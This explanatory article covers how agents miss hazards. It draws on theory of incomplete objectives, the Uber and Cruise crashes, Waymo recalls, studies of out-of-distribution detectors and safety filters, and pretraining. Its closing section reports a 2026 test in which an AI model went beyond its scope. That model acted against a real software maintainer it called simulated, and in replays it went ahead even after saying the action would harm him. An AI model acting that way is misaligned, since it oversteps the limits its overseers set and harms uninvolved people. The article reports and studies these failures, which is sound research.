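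After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road anywhere, and so that it kept an object's history when it reclassified the object. Uber also removed the braking delay. In the company's simulation of the accident, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time to avoid her.

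### Trading the missing variable away

A hospital robot gains nothing from a wet floor, but an agent has a reason to make other missing variables worse when protecting them would reduce its reward. For example, the robot that carried vaccines earned a point for each box it delivered and lost nothing if the vaccines spoiled. Suppose its cooling unit and its wheels share a battery. Energy saved on cooling can power more driving, so the robot maximises deliveries by letting the vaccines get warm.

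Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when this kind of trade does serious damage. Their model describes the world by L attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility U is continuous and increases with every attribute, but a shared limit, C(s) ≤ 0, prevents all of them from increasing together. Here s is the list of attributes, and C also increases with each one. Every attribute has a minimum value. The robot's objective covers only J of the attributes, with J < L, and the robot keeps changing the world to score better on it.

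Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its objective counts. This would increase its score, so the state could not have been final.

An attribute at its floor may do no harm, so a second theorem gives the conditions for a large loss. Suppose that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact. This roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Then for any objective that omits an attribute, and any level u, optimisation eventually brings utility below u if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Without compactness, there is no such guarantee. Diminishing returns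 can produce compactness, because gains in some attributes become worth less as losses in others grow.

A two-variable version for the vaccine robot shows why the floor matters. Let x be the number of boxes it delivers in a shift and y the number of degrees by which the vaccines stay below their 8 °C limit. Each extra box costs one degree of cooling, so the shared budget is x + y ≤ 10. The hospital's utility is

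U = x − 2^(−y)

The second term is the damage from warmth, which equals 1 at the limit and doubles with each degree above it. The robot's objective is x alone.

| Vaccine temperature | Degrees below the limit (y) | Boxes delivered (x) | Hospital's utility (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 4 | 6 | 5.9 |
| 8 °C | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 10 °C | −2 | 12 | 8 |
| 11 °C | −3 | 13 | 5 |
| 13 °C | −5 | 15 | −17 |
| 21 °C | −13 | 23 | −8,169 |

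The robot's score improves with every row. The hospital's utility also rises at first, so a short trial would look like a success. The building's temperature limits how far the utility can fall, because the vaccines cannot get warmer than the air around them. With the same objective, the robot would end at a utility of 8 in a 10 °C cellar, which is better than where it started, but at −8,169 in a 21 °C ward.

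Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar rise and fall in a model of an online content recommender. Its designers cared about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Optimising an objective that included any two of these eventually left overall utility below its starting level.

These theorems concern attributes missing from the objective rather than from the representation. The two gaps have the same effect if the agent calculates its reward from its learned features, because the reward then cannot depend on a variable the features lack. The result also requires competition for a shared resource and an agent that fully optimises its objective, so it does not imply that a delivery robot will seek out wet floors.

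In the model, the robot can avoid the loss by keeping every omitted attribute at its starting value, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge how hard this would be when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. People can also prevent the loss by regularly revising the objective to cover whatever matters most at the time. This works if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up.

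The damage can also depend on how capable the agent is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, studied fixed objectives that score outcomes and only approximate what the designer wants. They proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with almost any such objective produces a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about their preferences. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, as when an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and gives valuable results. The vaccine example fits this pattern, since a robot that could manage only 10 boxes a shift would stop close to the hospital's best outcome.

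### A recovery action that does harm

Many machines have a standard response to trouble, such as stopping, slowing down or pulling over. The machine selects this response using its current representation of the situation, so the response can be wrong if the representation is missing something important. Developers of self-driving cars call the intended result a "minimal risk condition". The term means only that the car has come to a stable stop, though other actions might carry less risk.

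A robotaxi operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, had an accident of this kind in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Koopman (2024) reconstructed it in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by lawyers and one by engineers. Parts of the engineering report are redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favorably as possible.

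A Cruise car with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian crossed the Cruise car's lane ahead of them, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, and 2.9 seconds later she had been thrown into the path of the Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 mph. Its front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

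The car pulled over because its collision detector had classified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over can be sensible after a minor side collision, but not with a person under the car. The software had stopped tracking the pedestrian reliably two seconds before the impact, and last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before it. After that, it detected only that something was in the road ahead.

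The car's body hid much of the woman from its laser scanners, but a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move. The car stopped when it detected a wheel slipping against the resistance of her body, though it never recognised the cause. It might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then.

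The Cruise car's software also did not consider collisions between other road users. Almost five seconds before the car hit the pedestrian, the software predicted paths on which she and the Nissan could collide, and the car continued at about the same speed after the Nissan hit her. According to the engineering report, the car could still have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It sent the brake command about half a second after she entered.

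The clearest learned component in Koopman's account is the machine-learning model that predicted the pedestrian would be out of the way in time. Because of that prediction, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crossed its lane. She did clear the lane, but the extra speed left less time to react when she came back into it. The automatic pullover was a design choice by Cruise, which allowed the car to move after a collision without first establishing where the pedestrian was or waiting for remote staff. It is less clear whether learned models or hand-written rules caused the car to lose track of her, misclassify the impact and fail to consider a collision between other road users.

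The engineers found no hardware or software fault. The Nissan's driver, who fled, caused the first collision, and the pedestrian had crossed against the signal. Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis stranded in traffic may have encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly. Cruise staff called the demand to track a pedestrian through such an event "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman responds that engineers should not let their own sense of what is plausible override a methodical safety process.

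### Closed lanes, floods and school buses

One of the more recent recalls by Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, comes close to a case of a missing category. In six events over two days in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into construction zones. Waymo reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that the cars "did not recognize" the signs. In May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco.

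Waymo said the defect may have occurred because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A failure of recognition could mean that the hazard was unencoded, while a wrong priority would mean that it was encoded but outweighed. The filing does not establish whether the software lacked a category for a closed ramp or had one and failed to apply it. Waymo's update addressed both possible causes and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

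Wilkins (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the problem returned in the autumn, with at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software again on 6 November, but a few days later three more cars entered freeway lanes closed off by cones.

In two other Waymo recalls, the software had detected the hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns a car with no passengers that came to a flooded road, detected water that might be too deep to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. The car's records showed that it had detected the water, though a bystander could easily have concluded that it could not recognise a flood. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely.

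The other recall involved cars that stopped for school buses and then moved off while the buses' red lights were still flashing. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After an update changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, it sometimes classified its own waiting car as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. As in the Cruise accident, a normally helpful manoeuvre created the danger, although Waymo reported no collisions. Waymo's remedy gave waiting for the bus priority over getting out of its way. Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* that the regulator was investigating a year later whether the remedy had worked.

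## Can the agent notice that something is missing?

Some of the cars in these accidents might have done less harm if their software had recognized the situation as unfamiliar and slowed the car or called for help. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are meant to flag such situations. They score how unusual each input is and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The usual measure of a detector's quality is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unusual input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

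Most detectors calculate their scores from features that a network learned for some other task. They can respond to a new hazard only if it changes those features, and a hazard missing from the representation doesn't change them.

### Three ways to score an input

Some detectors measure distance. They store the features of the training inputs and check how far away the features of a new input lie, either from the nearest stored examples or from the average of the nearest class. For distances from an average, a common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which compares a deviation with the normal spread of the data in the same direction. For a single feature, its square is

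(deviation / standard deviation)²

A deviation of 3 units therefore scores 36 if the feature's standard deviation is 0.5, but only 1 if it is 3.

Other detectors use the classifier's confidence. A classifier converts its features into a probability for each class, and the detector treats an input as unusual if even the highest probability is low. Ensemble detectors compare the answers of several networks trained from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where the training data determined the answer, so disagreement suggests an input that the data did not cover.

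If the hospital robot's encoder gives a wet corridor and a dry one the same representation, any score calculated from that representation is the same for both. If this is true of every wet corridor and its dry counterpart, the detector's AUROC is 50%, whether it uses distance, confidence or disagreement.

An ensemble of complete networks has a better chance, because each network has its own encoder and one of them may respond to shine. But if the same dry data led all of them to discard shine, their predictions will agree on the wet floor.

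Detectors can also fail when the features do contain the relevant variable. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a classifier's confidence shows how sure it is about which known class to choose, not whether the input belongs to any of them. They tested 14 image classifiers with several confidence scores. At thresholds that let 95% of normal images pass, an average of over 60% of unusual images also passed. The classifiers were also unsure about ordinary photographs of several objects, which the detectors could barely tell from unusual images (AUROC of about 60%).

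Disagreement within an ensemble has a different weakness. It reflects how much the training data leaves undecided, so it tends to shrink as the data grows. Li and colleagues showed that a related method, which represents uncertainty about a network's weights, got worse at detection as they added normal data. By this reasoning, an ensemble trained on ten million dry corridors may disagree less than one trained on ten thousand, although it has learned no more about wet ones.

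A network's task can also make its detectors better at spotting some new things than others. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign using only images without ink marks, then tested detectors on images with ink. A Mahalanobis detector had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Most of the 40 detection methods tested did worse on colours unlike the lesions. Those colours still made the classifier less accurate, by 9 percentage points for black ink and 20 for purple.

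According to the researchers, the distance-based detectors gave these results because differences in colour lie mostly along directions in which the features already vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis distance discounts deviations in those directions. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap. But finding those directions required examples of objects in different colours, so this fix suits novelty that someone has already anticipated.

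### Learning without labels

Robots often learn their features without labels, by predicting their next observation or by recognising two altered copies of an image as the same scene. This saves the work of labelling, and out-of-distribution detectors built on such features have done well on standard tests. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) proved in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that these detectors must fail under certain conditions.

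Their label blindness theorem divides each observation into two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. The training task depends only on x₁. The label that decides whether an input is normal or unusual, y₂, depends only on x₂. The developers train the encoder only on inputs with certain values of y₂, such as "dry". Under ideal compression, the resulting representation z then satisfies

I(x₂; z) = 0 and I(y₂; z) = 0

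so no detector that reads z can do better than chance at recognising the other values of y₂.

Most of this follows from the information-bottleneck argument, by which an ideal encoder drops whatever its task does not need. The extra step is that, if wetness is independent of corridor layout, leaving every wet corridor out of the training data does not change the encoder in any way a detector could use. The dry corridors have the same mix of layouts as the full set, so an encoder that learns to recognise layouts learns the same thing either way.

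Strict independence is rare, so Yang, Yu and Desell also designed the Adjacent OOD test. Standard tests often take the normal and unusual images from different datasets, such as photographs and handwritten digits, so a detector can tell them apart by style alone. The Adjacent OOD test instead withholds a random 25% of the classes in a single dataset during training, then checks whether the detector flags images from those classes. One dataset, for example, contains faces with seven expressions, and the detector has to flag the expressions withheld from training. The table shows the AUROC for four of the detectors.

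| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of a classifier trained with labels | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| Distance between self-supervised features | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Error in filling in hidden parts of the image | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| Model pretrained on captioned images | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

The self-supervised network had learned to match altered copies of the same image, which it can do from a person's identity without using their expression. The captioned-image model did well on cars and food, probably because captions often include the make of a car or the name of a dish. It did worse than chance on faces. People use words like "angry" more loosely in captions, for example for a picture of a fist.

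Labels helped, but the supervised detector was still weak. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar expressions, it also accepted 88.2% of new ones. Features learned without labels can sometimes be useful for this purpose, since the self-supervised detector did reasonably well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets of small photographs whose classes look less alike.

### A dog among the cats

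Labels help a detector notice an unusual input only if the features that predict the labels also distinguish that input. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with about 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', because nothing in training had required the network to tell the two apart. A Mahalanobis detector scored 0.537, barely better than guessing.

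To find out how much of such a failure comes from the features themselves, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both the normal and the unusual images. Developers of a real detector cannot do this because they do not know which unusual inputs it will meet. The oracle's errors on new images therefore give a limit on how well any detector using the same features can do, but only an approximate one, because a nonlinear classifier might do somewhat better.

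Larger models raised this limit slowly. Even with the largest model, trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on the hardest comparison was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. Real detectors did much worse than the oracle, largely because irrelevant features obscured the useful ones. When Li and colleagues kept only the most informative directions in the features, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that best exposed one kind of unusual image made the detector worse at finding others.

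Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, used a similar comparison to diagnose failures in networks that predict the physical properties of materials. They withheld groups of materials, such as all nitrides or all cubic crystals, and tested 15 detectors on 264 combinations of task, network and withheld group. Every detector's median AUROC was within one percentage point of chance. Yu and colleagues also trained probes to separate the withheld materials from the familiar ones. In some cases, a probe separated them almost perfectly although the detectors could not, so the features contained the difference but the detectors did not use it. In most cases, the probe also did no better than chance, which points to a gap in the encoder.

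These diagnoses are hard to separate. Yu and colleagues classified two of the five tasks as detector failures when they compared the probes with the average detector, but both tasks fell into a mixed category when they used the best single detector instead. The lack of a warning was also harmless in many cases, because in 111 of the 264 combinations the networks predicted the withheld materials at least as well as the familiar ones.

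### Looking beyond the task's features

A detector could model the observations directly, rather than rely on the task's features, and flag any that are improbable. This avoids the gaps in the encoder, but improbable inputs are not the same as inputs from a different source. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with normal readings spread around 0 and unusual ones spread around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Under a perfect model of the normal readings, −2 is as improbable as 2, although readings near −2 are almost always normal. Flagging improbable readings gives an AUROC of about 86%, while flagging high ones gives about 92%. But to flag high readings, a developer would have to know that the unusual ones are high.

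Robot cameras have a similar problem. Some detectors learn to reconstruct normal images and raise an alarm when a reconstruction is poor. *InFeR* (2025), a study of robot navigation, found that such detectors struggled to notice a blocked path when the obstacle had few visual features, and that one of them raised false alarms over fine texture. They would probably also struggle to detect a thin film of water on a plain floor.

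A second alternative is to use features from a network trained on a much wider range of images. Yang and colleagues, who proved that ideal encoders lose domain features, tested this on datasets that each cover a single domain, such as satellite images or tissue samples. They used DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large, varied collection of images, and left its features unchanged. Their detector measured the distance from a new image to its nearest neighbours in the training data.

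At a threshold that let 95% of normal images pass, the detector missed 0.9% of images from other domains but 79.7% of images from new classes within the same domain. Networks trained on each dataset's labels were worse at detecting images from other domains but better at detecting new classes. A nearest-neighbour detector using the features of one such network missed 25.8% of images from other domains and 64.4% of those from new classes.

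Yang and colleagues then combined the two sets of features in a two-stage detector. The first stage uses the pretrained features to reject images from outside the domain, with a threshold that accepts 99% of the training images. The second stage uses the features trained on labels to look for new classes among the remaining images. The combined detector missed 2.5% of images from other domains and 64.3% of new classes, so it did almost as well on each as the better stage alone. In one test with a different second stage, adding the pretrained features cut the share of chest X-rays that passed as colon tissue from 41.0% to 0.4%.

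The method depends on clean training data. A collection of rock photographs included images such as a marble countertop, and these oddities pushed the threshold so high that 52.5% of images from other domains passed. Even on the cleaner datasets, the second stage missed most new classes.

A wet corridor is hard to place in this scheme. It looks far more like a dry corridor than a chest X-ray looks like a tissue sample, though one could still call "dry corridors" a domain. So the poor results for new classes are probably the better guide to how often a detector would miss a wet corridor.

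### Treating uncertainty as danger

An alarm is useful to a robot only if the robot can then do something safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) builds the alarm into a safety filter, so that the robot avoids actions whose results its world model cannot predict. It extends the filter that Nakamura and colleagues had tested on the bag of sweets. That earlier filter is only as reliable as its world model's predictions.

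Seo and colleagues show how those predictions can cause the filter to miss a hazard. In a simulated driving task, the world model had no data about cars entering a forbidden area. When it simulated a car driving in, the car jumped back out to a safe position, so the filter detected no danger.

To detect such errors, they train an ensemble of five or ten small networks to predict the next representation from the current one and the proposed action. Each network gives a probability distribution rather than a single prediction. With H for entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, the uncertainty score is

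u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

If all the networks predict the same broad range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and u is zero. The outcome is then random, but the networks agree about how random it is. If each network confidently predicts something different, u is large, which suggests that the data did not cover this action. The filter then replaces its ordinary safety score ℓ(z) with

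min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is a threshold set by conformal calibration on held-out normal data and κ is a positive scaling constant. The new score is negative if the world model predicts a known failure or if u exceeds ε. Because the filter looks ahead, it also steers away from actions that would lead to high uncertainty later.

In one driving test, the training data consisted of 1,000 safe runs that never entered the dangerous area. The filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. An alternative that checked only whether the predicted state looked normal recognised 56% of the unsafe states, because a world model's false predictions can look normal. When Seo and colleagues loosened the threshold, the filter recognised only 43% of unsafe states.

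They then tested a simulated robot arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without toppling the stack. The table gives the results of 1,000 trials for each filter.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Uncertainty only, trained on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Known failures and uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |

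The filter trained only on successes comes closest to the case of a missing hazard, because its data contained no failures. It still prevented about a third of failures. The combined filter prevented about half, but it overrode the arm's chosen action far more often. A version that treated both randomness and ignorance as dangerous cut failures to 18% but left 28% of the trials unfinished. On a real robot arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga, the combined filter again led to fewer collapses than a filter that accounted only for recorded failures.

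These experiments show that uncertainty can compensate for missing examples of failure, but not that it can compensate for a missing variable. The car's position and the movement of the blocks were visible to the cameras and important for prediction, so training would have favored representing them in the world model. The ensemble takes only the representation and the action as input, so the proof about aliased states applies to this filter too. Seo and colleagues state that their method assumes a familiar, safe starting state and no unknown disturbances, and that it does not guarantee safety.

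Later filters have built on this work. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) adopts the same uncertainty criterion. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares the world model's predicted representation with the one the encoder produces from the next observation, and makes the filter more cautious when the two have recently differed. Such a filter could react once the hospital robot slips, but nothing would trigger it before then.

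### Harmless and harmful novelty

Even a detector that reliably recognises new situations may be a poor safety alarm, because many new situations are harmless. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that had learned to pick up a box and carry it to a target. The arm succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts under its training conditions. In separate tests, the researchers then doubled the box's dimensions, made it 20 times heavier, placed it near the edge of the table, set it moving, and replaced it with a sphere.

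The three detectors did well on the usual test, telling changed runs from normal ones, with average AUROCs of 89% to 90%. Haider and colleagues then asked whether an alarm would have come in time to prevent an accident, such as dropping the box on the floor. They replayed each run that ended in an accident and worked backwards to find the last moment when stopping the arm would still have prevented it. On average, this was between 10 and 20 time steps before the accident.

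By this measure, the detectors caught only 52% to 65% of the preventable accidents in time, and they raised an alarm in 81% to 85% of the cases that needed none. Some accidents left little opportunity to intervene. When the box was moving, stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of 68 accidents.

The heavy box is an example of an unsensed hazard variable. The arm's observations included the box's position and motion but not its weight, which had no visible effect until the arm tried to lift it. Two of the detectors caught 10% and 13% of the preventable accidents in time. The third, which predicted how the arm and the box would move and compared the prediction with what happened, caught 43%.

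Researchers had studied ensembles as a safety measure for some years before this. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents in small grid worlds, each with a goal and a square of lava, then tested them in new layouts. Agents that avoided the lava in every training layout sometimes walked into it in the new ones, even after training on 1,000 layouts. Averaging the judgements of nine agents reduced these accidents, as did a separate classifier that blocked dangerous moves.

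The same approach did not help much in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to jump over lava. A bad jump takes several steps to reach the lava, and the agent cannot correct it in mid-air. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, suspects that the ensemble also made the agent's actions less consistent from one step to the next. Disagreement within the ensemble did help to predict an accident one step ahead when the agents had trained on only 10 levels. It helped less ten steps ahead, or after training on more levels.

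These agents had met lava many times in training, and only its surroundings changed. The experiments therefore show that an agent can fail to recognise a familiar danger in a new place, which is an easier task than recognising a danger it has never met.

### When an alarm can be expected to work

An alarm is most likely to work when the new situation changes something that the features already track, as the oversized box did in Haider and colleagues' experiment. The arm's observations included the motion of the box and the gripper, and all three detectors distinguished these runs from normal ones with an AUROC of 99%. They also raised an alarm in almost every run, so the robot would need a fallback that is practical to use often. Stopping may be acceptable for an arm in a warehouse, but less so for a car on a motorway.

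A detector is also likely to flag inputs from an entirely different domain, provided that it uses broadly trained features. Such a detector should flag a chest X-ray that a hospital sends to a tissue classifier by mistake, and it might also flag images from a robot's camera that is covered or badly out of focus.

Alarms also tend to work better when a new situation makes the network's predictions much worse. In the materials experiments, when unusual materials were harder to predict than familiar ones, the AUROC of detectors based on distance or probability rose with the gap between the network's errors on the two groups. Yu and colleagues point out that measuring this gap requires the right answers for the unusual materials, so a developer can use it to explain past successes but not to predict whether an alarm will work.

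If a hazard stops the robot from making progress, the stall can signal the problem. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) applies this idea to policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It estimates progress from the policy's internal features and looks for when the estimate stops rising. This could reveal a jammed drawer or an object that has slipped out of reach. It would not protect the person in the hospital corridor, because the robot makes normal progress until it has to brake.

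Sometimes the agent does not need to recognise that a situation is new. Yang, Yu and Desell give the example of a system built to detect any disease, which still does its job if it classifies a new disease as a known one. Similarly, a robot that stops for every obstacle does not need an alarm for unfamiliar ones, as long as it detects them as obstacles. However, a detector of new situations would not have helped with the opaque bottle in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because full bottles were common in the training data and looked the same as empty ones.

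If the hospital robot first brakes 1 m from a person, it detects wheel slip too late to slow down in time. But if it has already braked for an empty junction on the same wet floor, the slip there could trigger the alarm while the person is still far away, giving the robot time to slow down.

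## Does broad pretraining close the gap?

The hospital robot learned only from dry corridors, so neither its features nor its alarms respond to a wet floor. Many newer agents start from a large model pretrained on text and images from across the internet, which developers then adapt to a particular job. The adapted model might be a language model that operates software or a vision-language-action (VLA) model that controls a robot. The pretraining data includes many accounts of people slipping on wet floors.

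Broad pretraining should help most with hazards that a narrowly trained encoder would drop. It adds no sensors, so the agent still can't sense hazards that its existing sensors miss. It is less clear whether pretraining helps with variables that the agent represents but doesn't use, because a model that can describe a danger may still act as if the danger were absent.

### Hazards missing from the agent's own examples

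Broad pretraining can teach a general-purpose model that water lowers friction, that vaccines spoil when they get warm and that a book under a vase should stay where it is. No dataset of robot recordings covers as much. Some of this knowledge transfers to hazards missing from the agent's own examples.

Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EnvTrap* with a guard, a vision-language model that receives an image and a proposed action and predicts whether the action will cause harm. They had already fine-tuned the guard on some household hazards. To get new hazards, they gave GPT-5 an ordinary task, a list of objects and a safe layout, but no information about the guard's training. They screened its proposals and kept two. In one, an object sits in the gap of a drawer and falls when the robot opens the drawer. In the other, an object stands in the path of a door that the robot is pushing.

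Three VLA models, which had learned the ordinary tasks from safe demonstrations only, each made 40 attempts in the dangerous layouts. They caused the accident in 101 of 120 attempts (84.2%) without the guard and in 29 of 120 (24.2%) with it. The guard also reduced successes in the safe layouts from 76 to 67 out of 120.

This is good evidence that a guard can recognise hazards absent from its fine-tuning, but the test covered only two hazards, and the guard's training had included other objects in the path of a moving door. The test also cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning.

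Without the guard, however, the three VLA models caused the accident in more than four out of five attempts, even though they also start from broadly pretrained models. The comparison with the guard is uneven, because the guard's fine-tuning included hazards and theirs did not, but pretraining alone clearly did not make up for demonstrations in which nothing went wrong.

### Why safe behaviour transfers less well

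Agents can often do a new task but fail to do it safely. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this is partly due to the nature of safety, not only to weak training methods. They train agents to imitate a teacher on one set of tasks, then test them on new ones. One kind of teacher does the task and ignores safety, while the other also avoids banned states or copes with disturbances such as gusts of wind.

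Slutzky and colleagues define the banned states as known to the agent. An agent that enters one during a new task has therefore failed to use a variable it had encoded, so the work addresses unused variables, not variables missing from the agent's representation.

The argument depends on how sharply the right behaviour changes when the task changes slightly. Suppose the hospital robot knows how to reach one bed, and its next destination is 10 cm to the left. If nothing is in the way, the shortest route hardly changes. But if there is an open stairwell in the way, those 10 cm may move the best safe route from the right side of the stairwell to the left. A robot that adjusted its old route slightly would do well without the stairwell and badly with it.

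The Lipschitz constant of a function f measures this sharpness. It is the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that produced it:

Lip(f) = max over a ≠ b of |f(a) − f(b)| / |a − b|

If the constant is 2, two tasks that are 0.1 apart have right answers at most 0.2 apart. If it is 50, the answers can be up to 5 apart, and the agent needs training tasks much closer together to be equally sure of its answer to a new one. Earlier theoretical work links a higher constant to harder generalisation.

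Slutzky and colleagues worked this out for a standard control problem, in which the state x changes according to

next x = Ax + Bu + Dw

Here u is the action and w is a disturbance. The reward penalises deviations of x from zero, weighted by a matrix Q, and effort, weighted by a matrix R. Each task is a different Q. The ordinary controller maximises the expected reward, while the safe one maximises the reward under the worst disturbances of a limited total size. Both controllers have the form u = Kx, so an agent that generalises across tasks has to learn how K depends on Q. Under certain conditions,

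Lip(K_safe) ≥ c × Lip(K_unsafe), where c = α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖² ‖R⁻¹‖)]

The bars denote the size of a matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the matrices are aligned. With a single state variable, α is 1. If B and R are also 1, then c = 1/(6A), where A is the fraction of a deviation that remains one step later if the controller does nothing. For A = 0.1, the safe controller depends on the task at least 1.7 times as sharply as the ordinary one, and for A = 0.01 at least 17 times. For A = 0.2, c is 0.83, so the theorem doesn't show which controller depends on the task more sharply. In numerical estimates, the safe controller consistently had the higher constant, even where c was below 1 or the theorem's conditions did not hold.

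The theorem assumes that the agent copies its teacher perfectly on the training tasks, so more data about those tasks would not remove the difference. The theorem covers disturbances but not banned states, while the experiments cover both. The experiments measure the distance between the agent's output and its teacher's for the same input, rather than reward, because a safety requirement changes how much reward is attainable. These errors are comparable only within each setting.

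| Setting | What the teacher does about safety | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Ignores it | 1.4 | 34 |
| Linear control | Handles disturbances | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Quadcopter | Ignores it | 0.33 | 25 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids banned regions | 0.61 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Handles disturbances | 0.71 | 194 |
| Customer management | Ignores it | 15.8 | 16.9 |
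| Customer management | Follows safety requirements | 16.5 | 25.9 |

In the quadcopter experiment, a small neural network flew a simulated four-rotor drone to a target position. The banned regions were randomly placed cubes that stayed the same from task to task, and the disturbance was a push of limited strength in the most damaging direction. On targets from training, the differences between teachers were within the variation between repeated runs. On new targets, the agents with safe teachers made errors about six and eight times as large as those of the agent whose teacher ignored safety.

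The customer-management experiment is more relevant to pretraining because its agent was a language model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The agent worked in a text-only web browser on tasks such as creating an account with a given name and email address. Its teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without safety requirements in its instructions. These requirements included telling the user before saving personal information and warning them about an invalid email address. Moving to new tasks raised the agent's error by 7% when the teacher had no safety requirements and by 57% when it had them.

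A pretrained agent showed the same pattern as the drone, though less strongly. The measures differ too much to attribute the weaker pattern to pretraining. A one-billion-parameter model is also tiny by current standards, and a larger one might carry the safety requirements over better. An imitation error is not necessarily an accident, since an agent can depart from its teacher and still be safe. All of these agents learned by imitation, so the results may not apply to agents that learn from the consequences of their actions.

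### A correct answer and a harmful action

Evidence about much larger models comes from a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it acted against the maintainer of a real software project, whom it described as simulated. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

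Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in a simulation with no internet connection. They stopped just before the harmful action and edited the model's summary of its progress, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer.

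With about four of these additions, the model usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside the test's scope. But when it carried on with the task, it went ahead in every replay, even with all 16 additions.

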